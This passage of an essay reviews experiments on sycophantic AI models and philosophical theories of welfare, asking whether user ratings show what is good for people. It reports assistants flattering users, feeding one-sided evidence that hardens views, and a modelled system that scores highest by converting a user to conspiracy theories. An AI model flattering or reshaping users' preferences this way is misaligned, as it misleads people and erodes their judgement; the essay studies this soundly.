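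A d of 0.20 is a small effect. If answers in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen user of the neutral assistant would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the validating one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Both groups were fairly satisfied on average. The result also calls for caution because satisfaction was an exploratory measure, though the researchers had registered it in advance. Of their four primary outcomes, only the preference for AI advice over human advice shifted significantly. Validated users didn't feel less understood by other people, show less intellectual humility or rate themselves further above average than users of the neutral assistant. The comparison also can't show whether people would have been more satisfied with no assistant.

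Still, the explanation Ibrahim and colleagues offer is plausible and a bit disturbing. Users of the neutral assistant felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but for users of the validating assistant the difference was only 0.13 points. This narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction, although such an analysis can't prove that one caused the other. Friends may have been as understanding as before, but seemed less so compared with an assistant that never gets tired or has a bad day.

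Users of the challenging assistant felt less understood than users of the validating one, found the conversations less helpful, felt less good afterwards and were less inclined to act on the advice. They were also less certain of their views, which may be good if those views were doubtful. Over the three weeks, however, general mood did not differ between users of the validating assistant and users of the other two.

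Finally, the researchers had 500 people try all three assistants, unlabelled and in random order, and choose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The validating assistant was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging assistant more often called its advice objective. So the majority knew roughly what they were choosing, and a large minority preferred one of the other assistants.

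### Beliefs and decisions

An assistant that always agrees can also mislead people about the world. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in three experiments on political conversation with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. As Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, participants in the first experiment discussed gun control with GPT-4o. Some used a version that validated their views, some used one that questioned their views, and some used the ordinary chatbot. A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

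Validation made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreement did the opposite, but the changes were modest. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the disagreeable one lowered extremity by 2.28. The ordinary chatbot did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to. People preferred the validating chatbot and judged it unbiased, but thought the disagreeable one highly biased.

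The third experiment separated two parts of sycophancy, one-sided facts and validation. Some versions of the assistant presented facts for or against the user's side, and others merely agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts did most to make attitudes more extreme, while validation did most to make the conversation enjoyable. In politics, an assistant that is warm towards the user and even-handed with the evidence could perhaps keep much of what people like while avoiding most of what distorts their views. That would not necessarily help with friendships, where feeling understood by the assistant seems to be part of the problem.

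Selective evidence can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly well. Batista and Griffiths (2026) explain why in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Suppose a user is trying to work out a hidden rule behind some numbers and is torn between a narrow rule and a broad one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives

odds of narrow rule after examples = odds before × P(examples | narrow) / P(examples | broad)

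In an invented example, a user starts at even odds between a narrow rule and a broad one, and each example that fits the narrow rule is twice as likely under that rule as under the broad one. The assistant, trying to be helpful, supplies three such examples. The odds in favor of the narrow rule rise to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or about 89% confidence, even if the broad rule is true. The user mistakenly treats examples that the assistant chose to suit the guess as a fair sample of the world.

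Batista and Griffiths gave people this kind of task and found that an ordinary GPT chatbot behaved indistinguishably from one instructed to supply confirming evidence. The confidence of people using the ordinary chatbot rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds. Unlike people using the chatbots, those who saw randomly drawn sequences had to deal with examples that contradicted their expectations.

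A user who knows that the assistant picks examples to suit the guess should stay at 50% confidence. Such examples would appear whichever rule was true, so the ratio in the formula is one. Whether flattery misleads people therefore depends partly on whether they recognise it and allow for it.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports the strongest test so far of whether sycophantic advice makes decisions worse. Its 1,510 participants each did ten tasks from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, investing in a fund and sharing $3 with a stranger. For each task, they first said which way they were leaning. They then made their decision, either immediately or after chatting for up to four minutes with an ordinary assistant or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

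The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's initial leaning. Yet users who began on opposite sides ended 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat. They would have ended further apart if the assistant had pushed them further the way they were leaning. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% had predicted that the advice would drive choices apart.

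Making the assistant more sycophantic weakened the benefit, leaving the two sides about as far apart as with no assistant. People also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This fits with Naveed and Fain's finding that telling an already agreeable model to flatter users did not improve its ratings. Users appear to like a fair amount of validation, but only up to a point, and companies may already be supplying about as much as users want.

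Conlon and Schwardmann think the assistant helped because it told people things they didn't know. Users' choices converged more when it stated more facts and raised more points against the user's leaning. They suggest people expect a chatbot to take their side and so discount its support, and they found that frequent users of AI benefited at least as much as others. But many of Cheng and colleagues' participants called a sycophantic assistant "objective" or "fair", so they did not seem to be discounting its support.

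The difference in subject probably matters. An assistant can tell someone a lot about tax or probability, and a few useful facts can outweigh a good deal of flattery. But it knows nothing about Dana's sister beyond what Dana has typed. Someone filling in a tax exercise also has little pride at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann's results are good evidence against the claim that sycophantic assistants generally make decisions worse, but we can infer little from them about quarrels.

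Removing the flattery can also bring very little benefit. Besides the policy discussions, Naveed and Fain had 198 people draft two emails, one complaining about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revise them with an assistant's feedback. Those with the accuracy-first assistant added more words, but their final emails were no better than anyone else's. In the policy discussions, people changed their opinions at similar rates whichever assistant they used, but their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary one. Two short emails may have been too easy for better feedback to make a noticeable difference, but the study found no measurable benefit to users that would make up for the less pleasant conversation.

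### Mood, loneliness and taking advice

Most of these experiments measured judgements and attitudes. Trials that measured well-being more directly have mostly varied something other than validation, so they provide less direct evidence of its effects.

The largest study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), had 2,302 people in Britain talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had sought personal advice said they had followed it. In the control group, 59.5% had followed whatever suggestions came up. People were about as willing to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice.

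The researchers combined ten questionnaires on things like mood, anxiety and depression into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower, by 0.09, than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had gone. Everyone in the trial, including the control group, talked to a friendly chatbot, so the result doesn't show that AI advice is useless. Thinking about a problem such as a bad marriage may also be worth feeling worse for a while.

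People who had followed the advice reported feeling better than those who had not. The same was true of people who had followed suggestions about hobbies, so the advice itself may have made little difference. People with the energy to act on a suggestion may already have been getting better.

Luettgau and colleagues did not vary how sycophantic the assistant was, and its overall sycophancy did not predict whether people followed its advice. When they broke sycophancy into parts, people were more likely to follow advice that came with more flattery. This finding was exploratory, and people who invite flattery may be more inclined to follow advice anyway. If it holds up, validation can affect users' welfare by making them more likely to follow advice, and whether they benefit will depend on how good the advice is.

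In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, 992 people sought relationship advice from an AI assistant on five consecutive days. Some used a personalised version that had information about them, which increases undeserved agreement in some models. They followed advice slightly more often, 77.7% of the time rather than 73.6%, and had slightly higher well-being at the follow-up. But people's sense of closeness to the assistant and their opinion of its competence changed over the week mainly because of repeated use rather than personalisation. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, too, people felt increasingly understood even by the neutral assistant, which remembered nothing between conversations. Part of the attachment that people form may therefore not depend on flattery.

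*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab with 981 people, which also looked at how much people use an assistant. The researchers assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the main outcomes as loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

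Being assigned personal conversations rather than open-ended ones made people slightly lonelier but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less. The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so loneliness may have been a cause of heavy use as well as a result.

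We can't learn much about rare, severe harms from these trials. Luettgau and colleagues checked whether some individuals had got worse even though the averages hadn't changed. Around 6–8% of participants crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety, at similar rates in every group, including the one that talked about hobbies. The researchers also filtered out harmful replies before participants saw them. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in about one in 1,300 of Claude's conversations. At that rate, a trial with 2,302 conversations would contain about two cases, too few to show up in an average.

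These trials also collected only three weeks of data, too little to show whether validation causes harm slowly. A small drop in people's satisfaction with their friends might fade once the novelty of the assistant wears off, or it might grow over several years until people stop calling them.

### What each measure counts as harm

Even a perfect ten-year trial would require choosing which outcomes to measure, and any choice would depend on a view of what it means for a life to go well.

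Cheng and colleagues treat a fall in willingness to repair a relationship as harmful, which is reasonable if close relationships are good for people. But some relationships are bad for the people in them, and a person who finally stops apologising to a bullying partner would score worse on this measure. An apology also benefits the person who receives it. If Dana never apologises to her sister and this never bothers her, her sister has lost something, but we would need a further argument to show that Dana has too.

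Measuring satisfaction with one's social life avoids that problem because people judge their own lives. But satisfaction can fall because people's standards have risen while their friendships stay the same. A higher standard may be the beginning of an improvement for someone whose friends really are neglectful, but it only makes someone with ordinary, decent, occasionally distracted friends less satisfied. The drop from 5.70 to 5.51 could include both sorts of people.

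Extremity and certainty are even weaker measures of welfare. An extreme opinion can be correct, and a person can be confidently wrong about immigration for a lifetime without suffering for it. To count that person as worse off, we have to hold that true or well-founded belief is good for people in itself, or show that the error leads to some other harm. Conlon and Schwardmann could measure accuracy on tasks with a right answer, but there was no right answer to how much to give a stranger, so the fact that people's choices ended closer together doesn't show that either side chose better.

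The main accounts of welfare can therefore disagree about the same trial. Someone who thinks people do well when they get what they want could point to the 54.6% who chose the validating assistant. A hedonist would note that its users felt better after each conversation and that their overall mood was no worse, and would probably call it harmless or mildly good. Only someone who counts good relationships separately, or who gives special weight to how satisfied people are with them, has reason to worry about Ibrahim and colleagues' result, and even then the loss was small.

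## Is getting what you want the same as doing well?

Most of the people who tried all three of Ibrahim and colleagues' assistants chose to keep the validating one. Anyone who concludes from this alone that it was the best one for them is probably assuming that people do well to the extent that they get what they want. Many economists accept this view, which is called the simple desire theory or the preference-satisfaction account.

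The account supports thumbs-up ratings less than one might expect. Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that a desire normally counts as fulfilled if the desired thing happens, whether or not the person feels fulfilled or even finds out. If Dana wants her sister's forgiveness, an assistant's reply that makes her feel forgiven does not give her what she wants.

### Why welfare might consist in getting what you want

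The account is attractive mainly because it ties a person's welfare to what that person cares about. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, quotes the philosopher Peter Railton, who thought it "intolerably alienated" to suppose that someone's good might fail to engage them in any way. If an assistant keeps giving Dana poetry, which doesn't interest her and never will, it is hard to see how this benefits her. The account can also explain why friendship and knowledge, which may look like counterexamples, seem good for everyone, since nearly everyone wants them.

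People also tend to know their own situation best. Dana knows how her sister reacted to their last quarrel and how hard it would be for her to apologize, while the assistant knows only what she has typed. This is a good reason to defer to people's preferences, but it doesn't show that welfare consists in satisfying them. Preferences might just be the best evidence we have of what is good for people.

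Economists had another reason to equate welfare with getting what you want, which is that preferences can be measured. Heathwood describes how Arthur Pigou, in 1920, still thought that welfare consisted of states of mind, but wanted to measure it in money and saw that he could do so only through what people desire. Later economists dropped the states of mind and treated the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself. Heathwood says that a theory of welfare isn't more likely to be true because it makes welfare easier to measure. A company that collects millions of clicks may be tempted to take the same step as those economists.

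### The stranger and the drug

Derek Parfit devised two of the best-known objections. In the first, from *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), he imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The stranger later recovers, but Parfit never meets them again or hears of it. If every fulfilled desire makes a person's life go better, the recovery has made Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible.

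One reply is to count only desires about one's own life. That seems to exclude too much, since a devoted fan surely gains something when the team wins. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends a different reply, that a fulfilled desire benefits people only if they are aware that it has been fulfilled. But this makes it hard to explain how a spouse's affair could harm someone who never discovers it.

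Which of these replies we accept affects how we judge sycophancy. Most people want not to be deceived, which is a desire about their own lives. If such desires count whether or not we learn the outcome, an assistant that misleads Dana makes her life go worse even if she never notices and gives it a thumbs-up. If they count only when we learn the outcome, flattery she never discovers may do her no harm unless it leads to some other loss.

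In Parfit's other case, he offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which he will always supply. The doses are neither pleasant nor painful. Few people would accept the offer, but if we add up fulfilled desires according to their strength, you would be better off accepting, because the daily cravings he satisfies outweigh your milder wish not to be an addict.

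Parfit's solution is to count only global preferences, which are about your whole life or a large part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer a life without the addiction, so the injections don't benefit you. But some people never form preferences about their lives as a whole, and they can still do well or badly.

Heathwood instead distinguishes two senses of wanting something. One is being disposed to try to get it, and the other is finding it attractive and looking forward to it. If only the second kind of wanting matters to welfare, the addict's doses do no good, because they hold no real appeal. The distinction also counts against treating heavy use of an assistant as a sign of benefit. Someone may open a chatbot every night out of habit, and usage figures can't show whether that person looks forward to it. Flattery is harder to rule out as a benefit, because people do find it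 attractive.

### False beliefs and reduced hopes

We sometimes want things that will harm us in ways we don't know about. *The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood, 2005) describes a thirsty man who wants to drink from a river, not knowing that it is polluted. A common response is to replace his actual preferences with those he would have if he knew the facts. Heathwood argues that this isn't necessary, because counting the man's actual desires over time already gives the right answer. Quenching his thirst is good in itself for him, but the resulting illness frustrates many of his other desires, so he would have been better off thirsty.

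The simple theory Heathwood defends comes down to a sum:

welfare = total strength of fulfilled basic desires − total strength of frustrated basic desires

A basic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. If I want to switch on the CD player only to hear a band, then only hearing the band counts toward how well I'm doing. Heathwood treated this restriction as generally accepted in 2005 but has since come to doubt it. A father who badly wants to see top marks on his son's school report seems to gain when he sees them, even if he wants them only as a means to something else.

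We can apply the sum to Dana with invented numbers. Her desire to hear tonight that she is right has a strength of 4, and her desire to stay close to her sister has a strength of 9. If reply A reassures her but leads to a lasting rift, her total is 4 − 9 = −5. If reply B withholds the reassurance but the sisters stay close, her total is −4 + 9 = 5. By her own desires, B is better for her, even if she sincerely prefers A tonight.

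Heathwood still calls the simple theory "probably false", because of cases like the stranger's recovery. But the argument shows that someone can hold that welfare depends on our actual desires and still deny that we always choose what is best for us.

The view that doing well means getting what you want is harder to defend when people have reduced their desires to fit their circumstances. The social theorist Jon Elster wrote about the fox in the fable who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen wrote about people who have been poor or oppressed for so long that they have learned to want very little. Suppose a lonely man has stopped wanting friends and now wants only his chatbot, which he rates highly every evening. He has everything he wants, yet his situation seems sad. Heathwood concedes that the view may be unable to explain why.

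Parfit partly answers this by also counting the preferences a person would have had in the other lives open to them. If the man could have made friends and would then have cared about them intensely, that life would have been better for him, even though he is content with this one. But if no such life was open to him, losing the desire may have spared him much frustration. Heathwood similarly argues that someone who will never be able to afford fine food is probably better off still liking mashed potatoes. We can't learn from the man's ratings whether he could have had friends.

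### What a thumbs-up can show

A thumbs-up does not measure welfare even if the preference-satisfaction account is true. When Dana chooses between A and B, she ranks two pieces of text, but most of what she wants for its own sake concerns her sister and herself, and the text is mainly a means to that. Sometimes people do want the text for its own sake, as with a joke, a story or a kind word at the end of a bad day. If a kind word was all Dana wanted, A gave her one, and her thumbs-up is good evidence of that.

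Counting choices also leaves out how strong people's desires are, which the account needs. If the 70 people who chose A each gained 1 unit from getting their preferred reply and the 30 who chose B each gained 5, A would produce 70 units and B 150. The preference model would still score A as far above B as if everyone cared equally, so training would favour A.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks that people's preferences are evidence of their welfare when those people are self-interested, well informed and good judges of what benefits them, but that preferences don't constitute welfare. Someone who rejects the preference-satisfaction account can therefore still have a reason to train on ratings, provided the raters meet those conditions.

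Dana may well be self-interested when she chooses A, because the quarrel is her own. But if she had chosen B because her sister deserves a fair hearing, her choice would be little evidence of what is good for her. In Heathwood's example, you leave the last slice of pizza for a friend. You may prefer that outcome and never regret it, and still have given something up. A paid rater's choice can't express self-interest either, because the rater has no stake in the quarrel.

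She isn't well informed, because she doesn't know how her sister will react or whether the assistant would have sided with her sister if her sister had asked instead. She also may not be a good judge, since she is angry and A has just told her what she hoped to hear. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, validation raised people's trust in the adviser, so the reply can influence the judgement we use to evaluate it.

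### When two parts of a person disagree

It may also be unclear which of Dana's preferences a rating should express. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a guest at a party who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A kind host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

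Their mathematical model describes someone using an online platform as two selves. The deliberate self decides whether to visit and cares about the value of what it sees. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. In the model, the platform's only goal is to make users happy, but it measures their happiness by how long they stay.

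Each visit has two phases. In the first, the deliberate self gains an average value v from each item and gives up W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. After each item, there is a probability q that it still wants more. In the second phase, the deliberate self has had enough, but the impulsive self carries on with probability p at each step. The averages are

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

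benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the deliberate self doesn't visit. Here is an example with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Chance p that the impulsive self carries on | Average items per visit | Benefit to the deliberate self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| More than 5/6 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

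A platform that judged its success by the length of visits would keep raising p until the benefit had disappeared. Visits would keep getting longer until users suddenly left. But longer visits can also be a good sign, so you can't tell from their length alone whether users are benefiting. If p stays at zero and the platform raises q to 0.9 by offering things that hold the deliberate self's interest for longer, the average visit is again ten items, and the benefit is ten.

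Content that is hard to put down can still be good for people. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content that becomes more valuable as it becomes more tempting. In that case, the deliberate self can do best with moderate temptation, though the longest visits again bring no benefit.

The model is about feeds of posts or videos, but it could also apply to an assistant that ends every reply with a tempting offer to continue. It offers a way to reason about usage figures, but it isn't evidence of how much people regret their use. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the deliberate self's preferences are the person's actual ones. A defender of the simple sum could reply that the impulsive self's enjoyment counts too. The deliberate self also isn't always wiser. Someone who works every evening and never lets a conversation run on may be following a plan that isn't very good for them.

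### Asking Twitter users what they want to see

If people's behaviour is a poor guide, a platform could ask them what they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how much difference this would make. They recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting what users would reply to, share or linger over, so it relied on revealed preferences. The participants rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

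The tweets that Twitter's ranking picked expressed more anger than the most recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). Overall, people wanted to see the ranked tweets very slightly more (0.06), but they wanted to see the ranked political tweets less (0.18). Earlier tests at Twitter had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. So for political tweets, what held people's attention differed from what they said they wanted.

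Milli and colleagues then worked out what a ranking by stated preferences would have shown each person. They took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and kept the ten the person most wanted. The result was happier and less angry, sad and anxious than Twitter's selection. It was also less partisan and contained less political hostility.

However, the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. The share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. The two rankings also did not differ significantly in how the tweets made readers feel about either side. People had asked for a more pleasant feed, and it was pleasant partly because it contained less criticism of their own side.

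This resembles the problem with validation. A user who rejects angry tweets may be making a considered choice, but that choice can still favour their own side. On the preference-satisfaction account, this may not harm the user, since people got more of what they wanted to see, and the main losers could be the people whose views they no longer encountered.

These results come from a small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. With more to choose from, users might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents. In another version, Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without political hostility. This greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without giving readers more tweets from their own side. The researchers could therefore respect users' stated preferences and still do better, but they had to add a goal that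 users hadn't stated.

### When the assistant changes what people want

So far we have assumed that people's preferences stay the same while the assistant tries to satisfy them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, but he would want to see them if he came to believe them. The system can expose him to them or leave him alone.

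Suppose developers score each step by what Bob wants at the time. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 because he still dislikes conspiracy theories, but each later one scores +100 because he believes them by then. Over three or more steps, the system gets its highest score by converting him. In Parfit's drug example, too, someone creates a strong desire and then keeps satisfying it. Converting Bob would also give a higher total in Heathwood's sum, unless his new beliefs frustrated enough of his other desires, such as keeping his friends.

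Scoring everything by what Bob wants at the end makes the problem worse. The AI can then raise its score by converting him even if there is only one step, because his earlier objections no longer count. The 2024 paper compares ordinary training on human feedback to this, since raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

Scoring the system on what Bob wanted at the start also has problems. If he was already a believer, the system would try to keep him one, even after he had begun to change his mind. The paper also adapts a case of Parfit's about Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system scored on his original ambition would push him to become a poet and then keep him at it.

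Looking only one step ahead isn't safe either, because nothing then discourages the system from using clickbait, which gets people's attention immediately but loses their trust later. The paper compares eight possible targets, and each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. The most cautious allows the system to act only in ways that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, the system could only do nothing, so it wouldn't be much use as an assistant.

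*Constructive Alignment* takes up the problem from there. The paper accepts that AI systems will influence what people want and tries to set limits on how they do so. It divides preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments to being a certain kind of person, and general values. Besides limiting how far and how fast an assistant may change a person's preferences, it proposes four other requirements:

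- The assistant should not create too much conflict between these layers, for example by feeding a want that undermines a commitment.
- The person should not reject the overall course of events when looking back on it.
- The assistant should not make the factual beliefs behind the person's preferences less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should favour keeping their options open.

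These requirements would catch some cases that ratings miss. If Dana now finds her friends tiring, she might approve of how things have gone, but her preferences could have shifted too far from what they would otherwise have been, or could rest on false beliefs about her sister. Approval in hindsight would be a weak requirement on its own, because Bob would approve of his conversion once he had been converted.

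The proposal is only a sketch, with no experiments. It doesn't settle how much change in a person's preferences to allow, or how to measure those preferences, which developers would have to estimate because nobody can observe them directly. It does suggest stricter requirements for systems with more influence over people, so the requirements would be looser for a tool that someone uses briefly than for an assistant they confide in every day.

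Its limits also don't follow from the preference-satisfaction account. Someone has to decide which changes are acceptable, and a person's preferences can't settle that if the changes would alter them. The paper's idea of well-being includes "objective dimensions of human flourishing" as well as getting what one wants. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that assistants should follow the norms of a good assistant instead of the user's preferences.

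## Should the target be what users would want if they knew more?

Dana chose reply A without knowing how her sister would react to the message. On the informed-preference account of welfare, what is good for Dana depends on what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. Wants that rest on a mistake no longer count, but the ones that do are still Dana's own, which was much of the appeal of the simple desire theory.

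Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two cases that favour the informed version. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing they are incompatible. Someone else has no desire to eat pineapple but would love the taste. Heathwood's simple sum can handle these cases too, but a developer may find the informed version easier to use, since they can apply it to one choice at a time instead of summing over a whole life.

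### From Sidgwick to Railton's adviser

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what they would now want if they accurately foresaw and adequately imagined the consequences of every course open to them. The imagining matters because Dana may accept that her sister might stop calling and still have no sense of what that would be like.

In 1979 Richard Brandt turned the idea into a test for individual desires. The person vividly and repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, reasons without logical mistakes, and sees which desires remain. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy. Dana's wish to hear that she is right might fade once she pictured her sister reading the message.

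People would keep some odd desires even if they knew more. John Rawls imagined a man whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in various lawns, even though he knows that nobody is interested and the numbers are useless. Rawls accepted that counting grass was this man's good. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing, welfare, utility and quality of life* objects that fulfilling a desire may not make anyone better off, even if the desire survives facts and logic.

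The economist John Harsanyi added a condition about mood. He defined a person's "true preferences" as those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in "a state of mind most conducive to rational choice" (quoted in Fumagalli 2025, *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*). What Dana would want if she knew everything but was still furious would not count. Harsanyi also wanted to exclude antisocial preferences such as malice and envy, a moral restriction that protects Dana's sister but does little to identify what is good for Dana.

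In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton imagines giving a person complete and vivid knowledge of themselves and their surroundings, along with unlimited powers of thought and imagination. He then asks what this improved self would want the actual person to want, if it were in that person's place. His example is Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie's improved self, Lonnie-Plus, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make him worse, and that clear fluids would soon help, although he would find them distasteful. Lonnie-Plus would therefore want Lonnie to want the fluids.

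The wording is roundabout because the improved self may have quite different needs from the actual person. The improved self presumably wants no more information, since it already has all of it, but the actual person may badly need some. Dana-Plus knows exactly how her sister would read the message, so she has no use for either reply. If we trained the assistant on what Dana-Plus wanted for herself, its best response would be not to reply.

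The answer is more useful if we ask what Dana-Plus would want for the Dana who is still angry and uninformed. By this test, B looks better than A because it gets Dana to think about her sister's reaction. But Dana-Plus also knows how Dana responds to questions when she is upset, just as Lonnie-Plus knows how much Lonnie would dislike the fluids. If B would only make Dana close the laptop and send the message, Dana-Plus would want her to get a different reply, perhaps one that calls her anger understandable and suggests waiting until morning.

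Railton thinks the fluids are good for Lonnie because of his dehydration, his tastes and the effects of milk, not because the adviser favors them. The adviser only takes account of those facts. Railton compares this with an ideally informed observer who puts the chance of some radioactive decay at one in five because that is the chance. The observer's opinion has no effect on the uranium. If Railton is right, an assistant might not have to simulate Dana-Plus. It could instead look for the facts about Dana and her sister that Dana-Plus would go by.

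### One missing fact or all of them

These versions differ greatly in how much they change the person. Fumagalli distinguishes informed preferences, which people can form from accurate information and careful judgement, from ideal preferences, which they would have with complete information and unlimited mental abilities. Reaching informed preferences takes only a modest correction, such as telling Dana that her sister lost her job on the day of the quarrel, while reaching ideal preferences takes a radical one. Fumagalli defends informed preferences and calls the ideal version untenable.

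Railton hoped to reach the radical version by small steps. We can often say how one new fact would change what someone wants. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A long series of such steps might lead to Lonnie-Plus, but Railton admits that this works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the result.

When users are missing more than one fact, the order in which they learn those facts might well affect what they want. Suppose Dana learns that her sister has lost her job, and then that her sister has told their mother one of Dana's secrets. Dana may put the telling down to stress. If she hears about the secret first, the lost job may sound like an excuse. She would have the same information either way but could want different things, and neither preference would be more informed than the other.

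The most ambitious use of radical correction applies it to all of humanity. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed that a superintelligent system should act on our "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, this is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, so far as their wishes would then agree. The writer Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of an earlier paper by Sobel, notes that this resembles the informed-preference account and suggests that objections to one may count against the other. A reader's comment on the outline distinguishes the two, because Yudkowsky's system would ask improved versions of people what to aim at, and they might answer that a good life has little to do with preferences. But the proposal also assumes that those improved people would agree, which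 Dana's case doesn't require.

### Comparing very different lives

Full information would include knowing what each life open to you would be like to live. In that earlier paper, from 1994, Sobel doubted that one adviser could know this. An adviser may need to live a life to really know it, so suppose the adviser lives them all, one after another, and remembers each. The later lives would then no longer be the ones we asked about, because a quiet life in the village where you were born is a different experience for someone who remembers three hundred others. The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But as Gwern's outline explains, such an adviser might have judged the lives differently at different times, and we would need a way to decide which judgement to trust.

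The philosopher Connie Rosati raised a related difficulty in 1995, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream leaves your tastes as they were, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness also means choosing which sensibilities to develop. Fully appreciating either life takes a certain sort of person, and an adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no personality left on which to base a preference.

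Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. Gwern rejects Sobel's demand that the adviser never make a mistake, arguing that any moral system will face cases it can't judge correctly. One reader of Gwern's outline gave a simpler answer, that if Alice spends a day reading a good book and Bob spends it being beaten up by angry baboons, surely we can tell which day was better. Another reader replied that settling an easy comparison doesn't show that we could settle every one.

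Most of the comparisons that matter for an assistant may be easy ones. Dana is choosing between two ways of handling one quarrel, and next month she will be much the same person whichever she picks. The objection is more serious when someone asks whether to have a child or enter a monastery. The assistant can still supply facts about money or daily routine, but it has little basis for saying which life the user would prefer after living both. Modest correction avoids the objection because it doesn't require the assistant to say this. Norlin and the philosopher Mark Murphy, whom Gwern quotes, broadly agree on this point.

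### Would Dana listen to her adviser?

Rosati also argued that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and that a fully informed adviser might care about quite different things. Norlin gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this makes them feel. If she lacks empathy herself, she may not care what the adviser wants, in the same way that someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it.

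Railton's version deals well with the pie, since an adviser who imagines being in the chocolate-hater's place wouldn't want her to order it. It deals less well with empathy, because the adviser now feels for the friends, and this may affect what it wants for her. Railton concedes that the adviser may be psychologically unable to set its own desires aside completely. Sobel even considered that the adviser might find the actual person so pathetic that it would wish them dead. Gwern dismisses this as treating an idealised judge like a human being.

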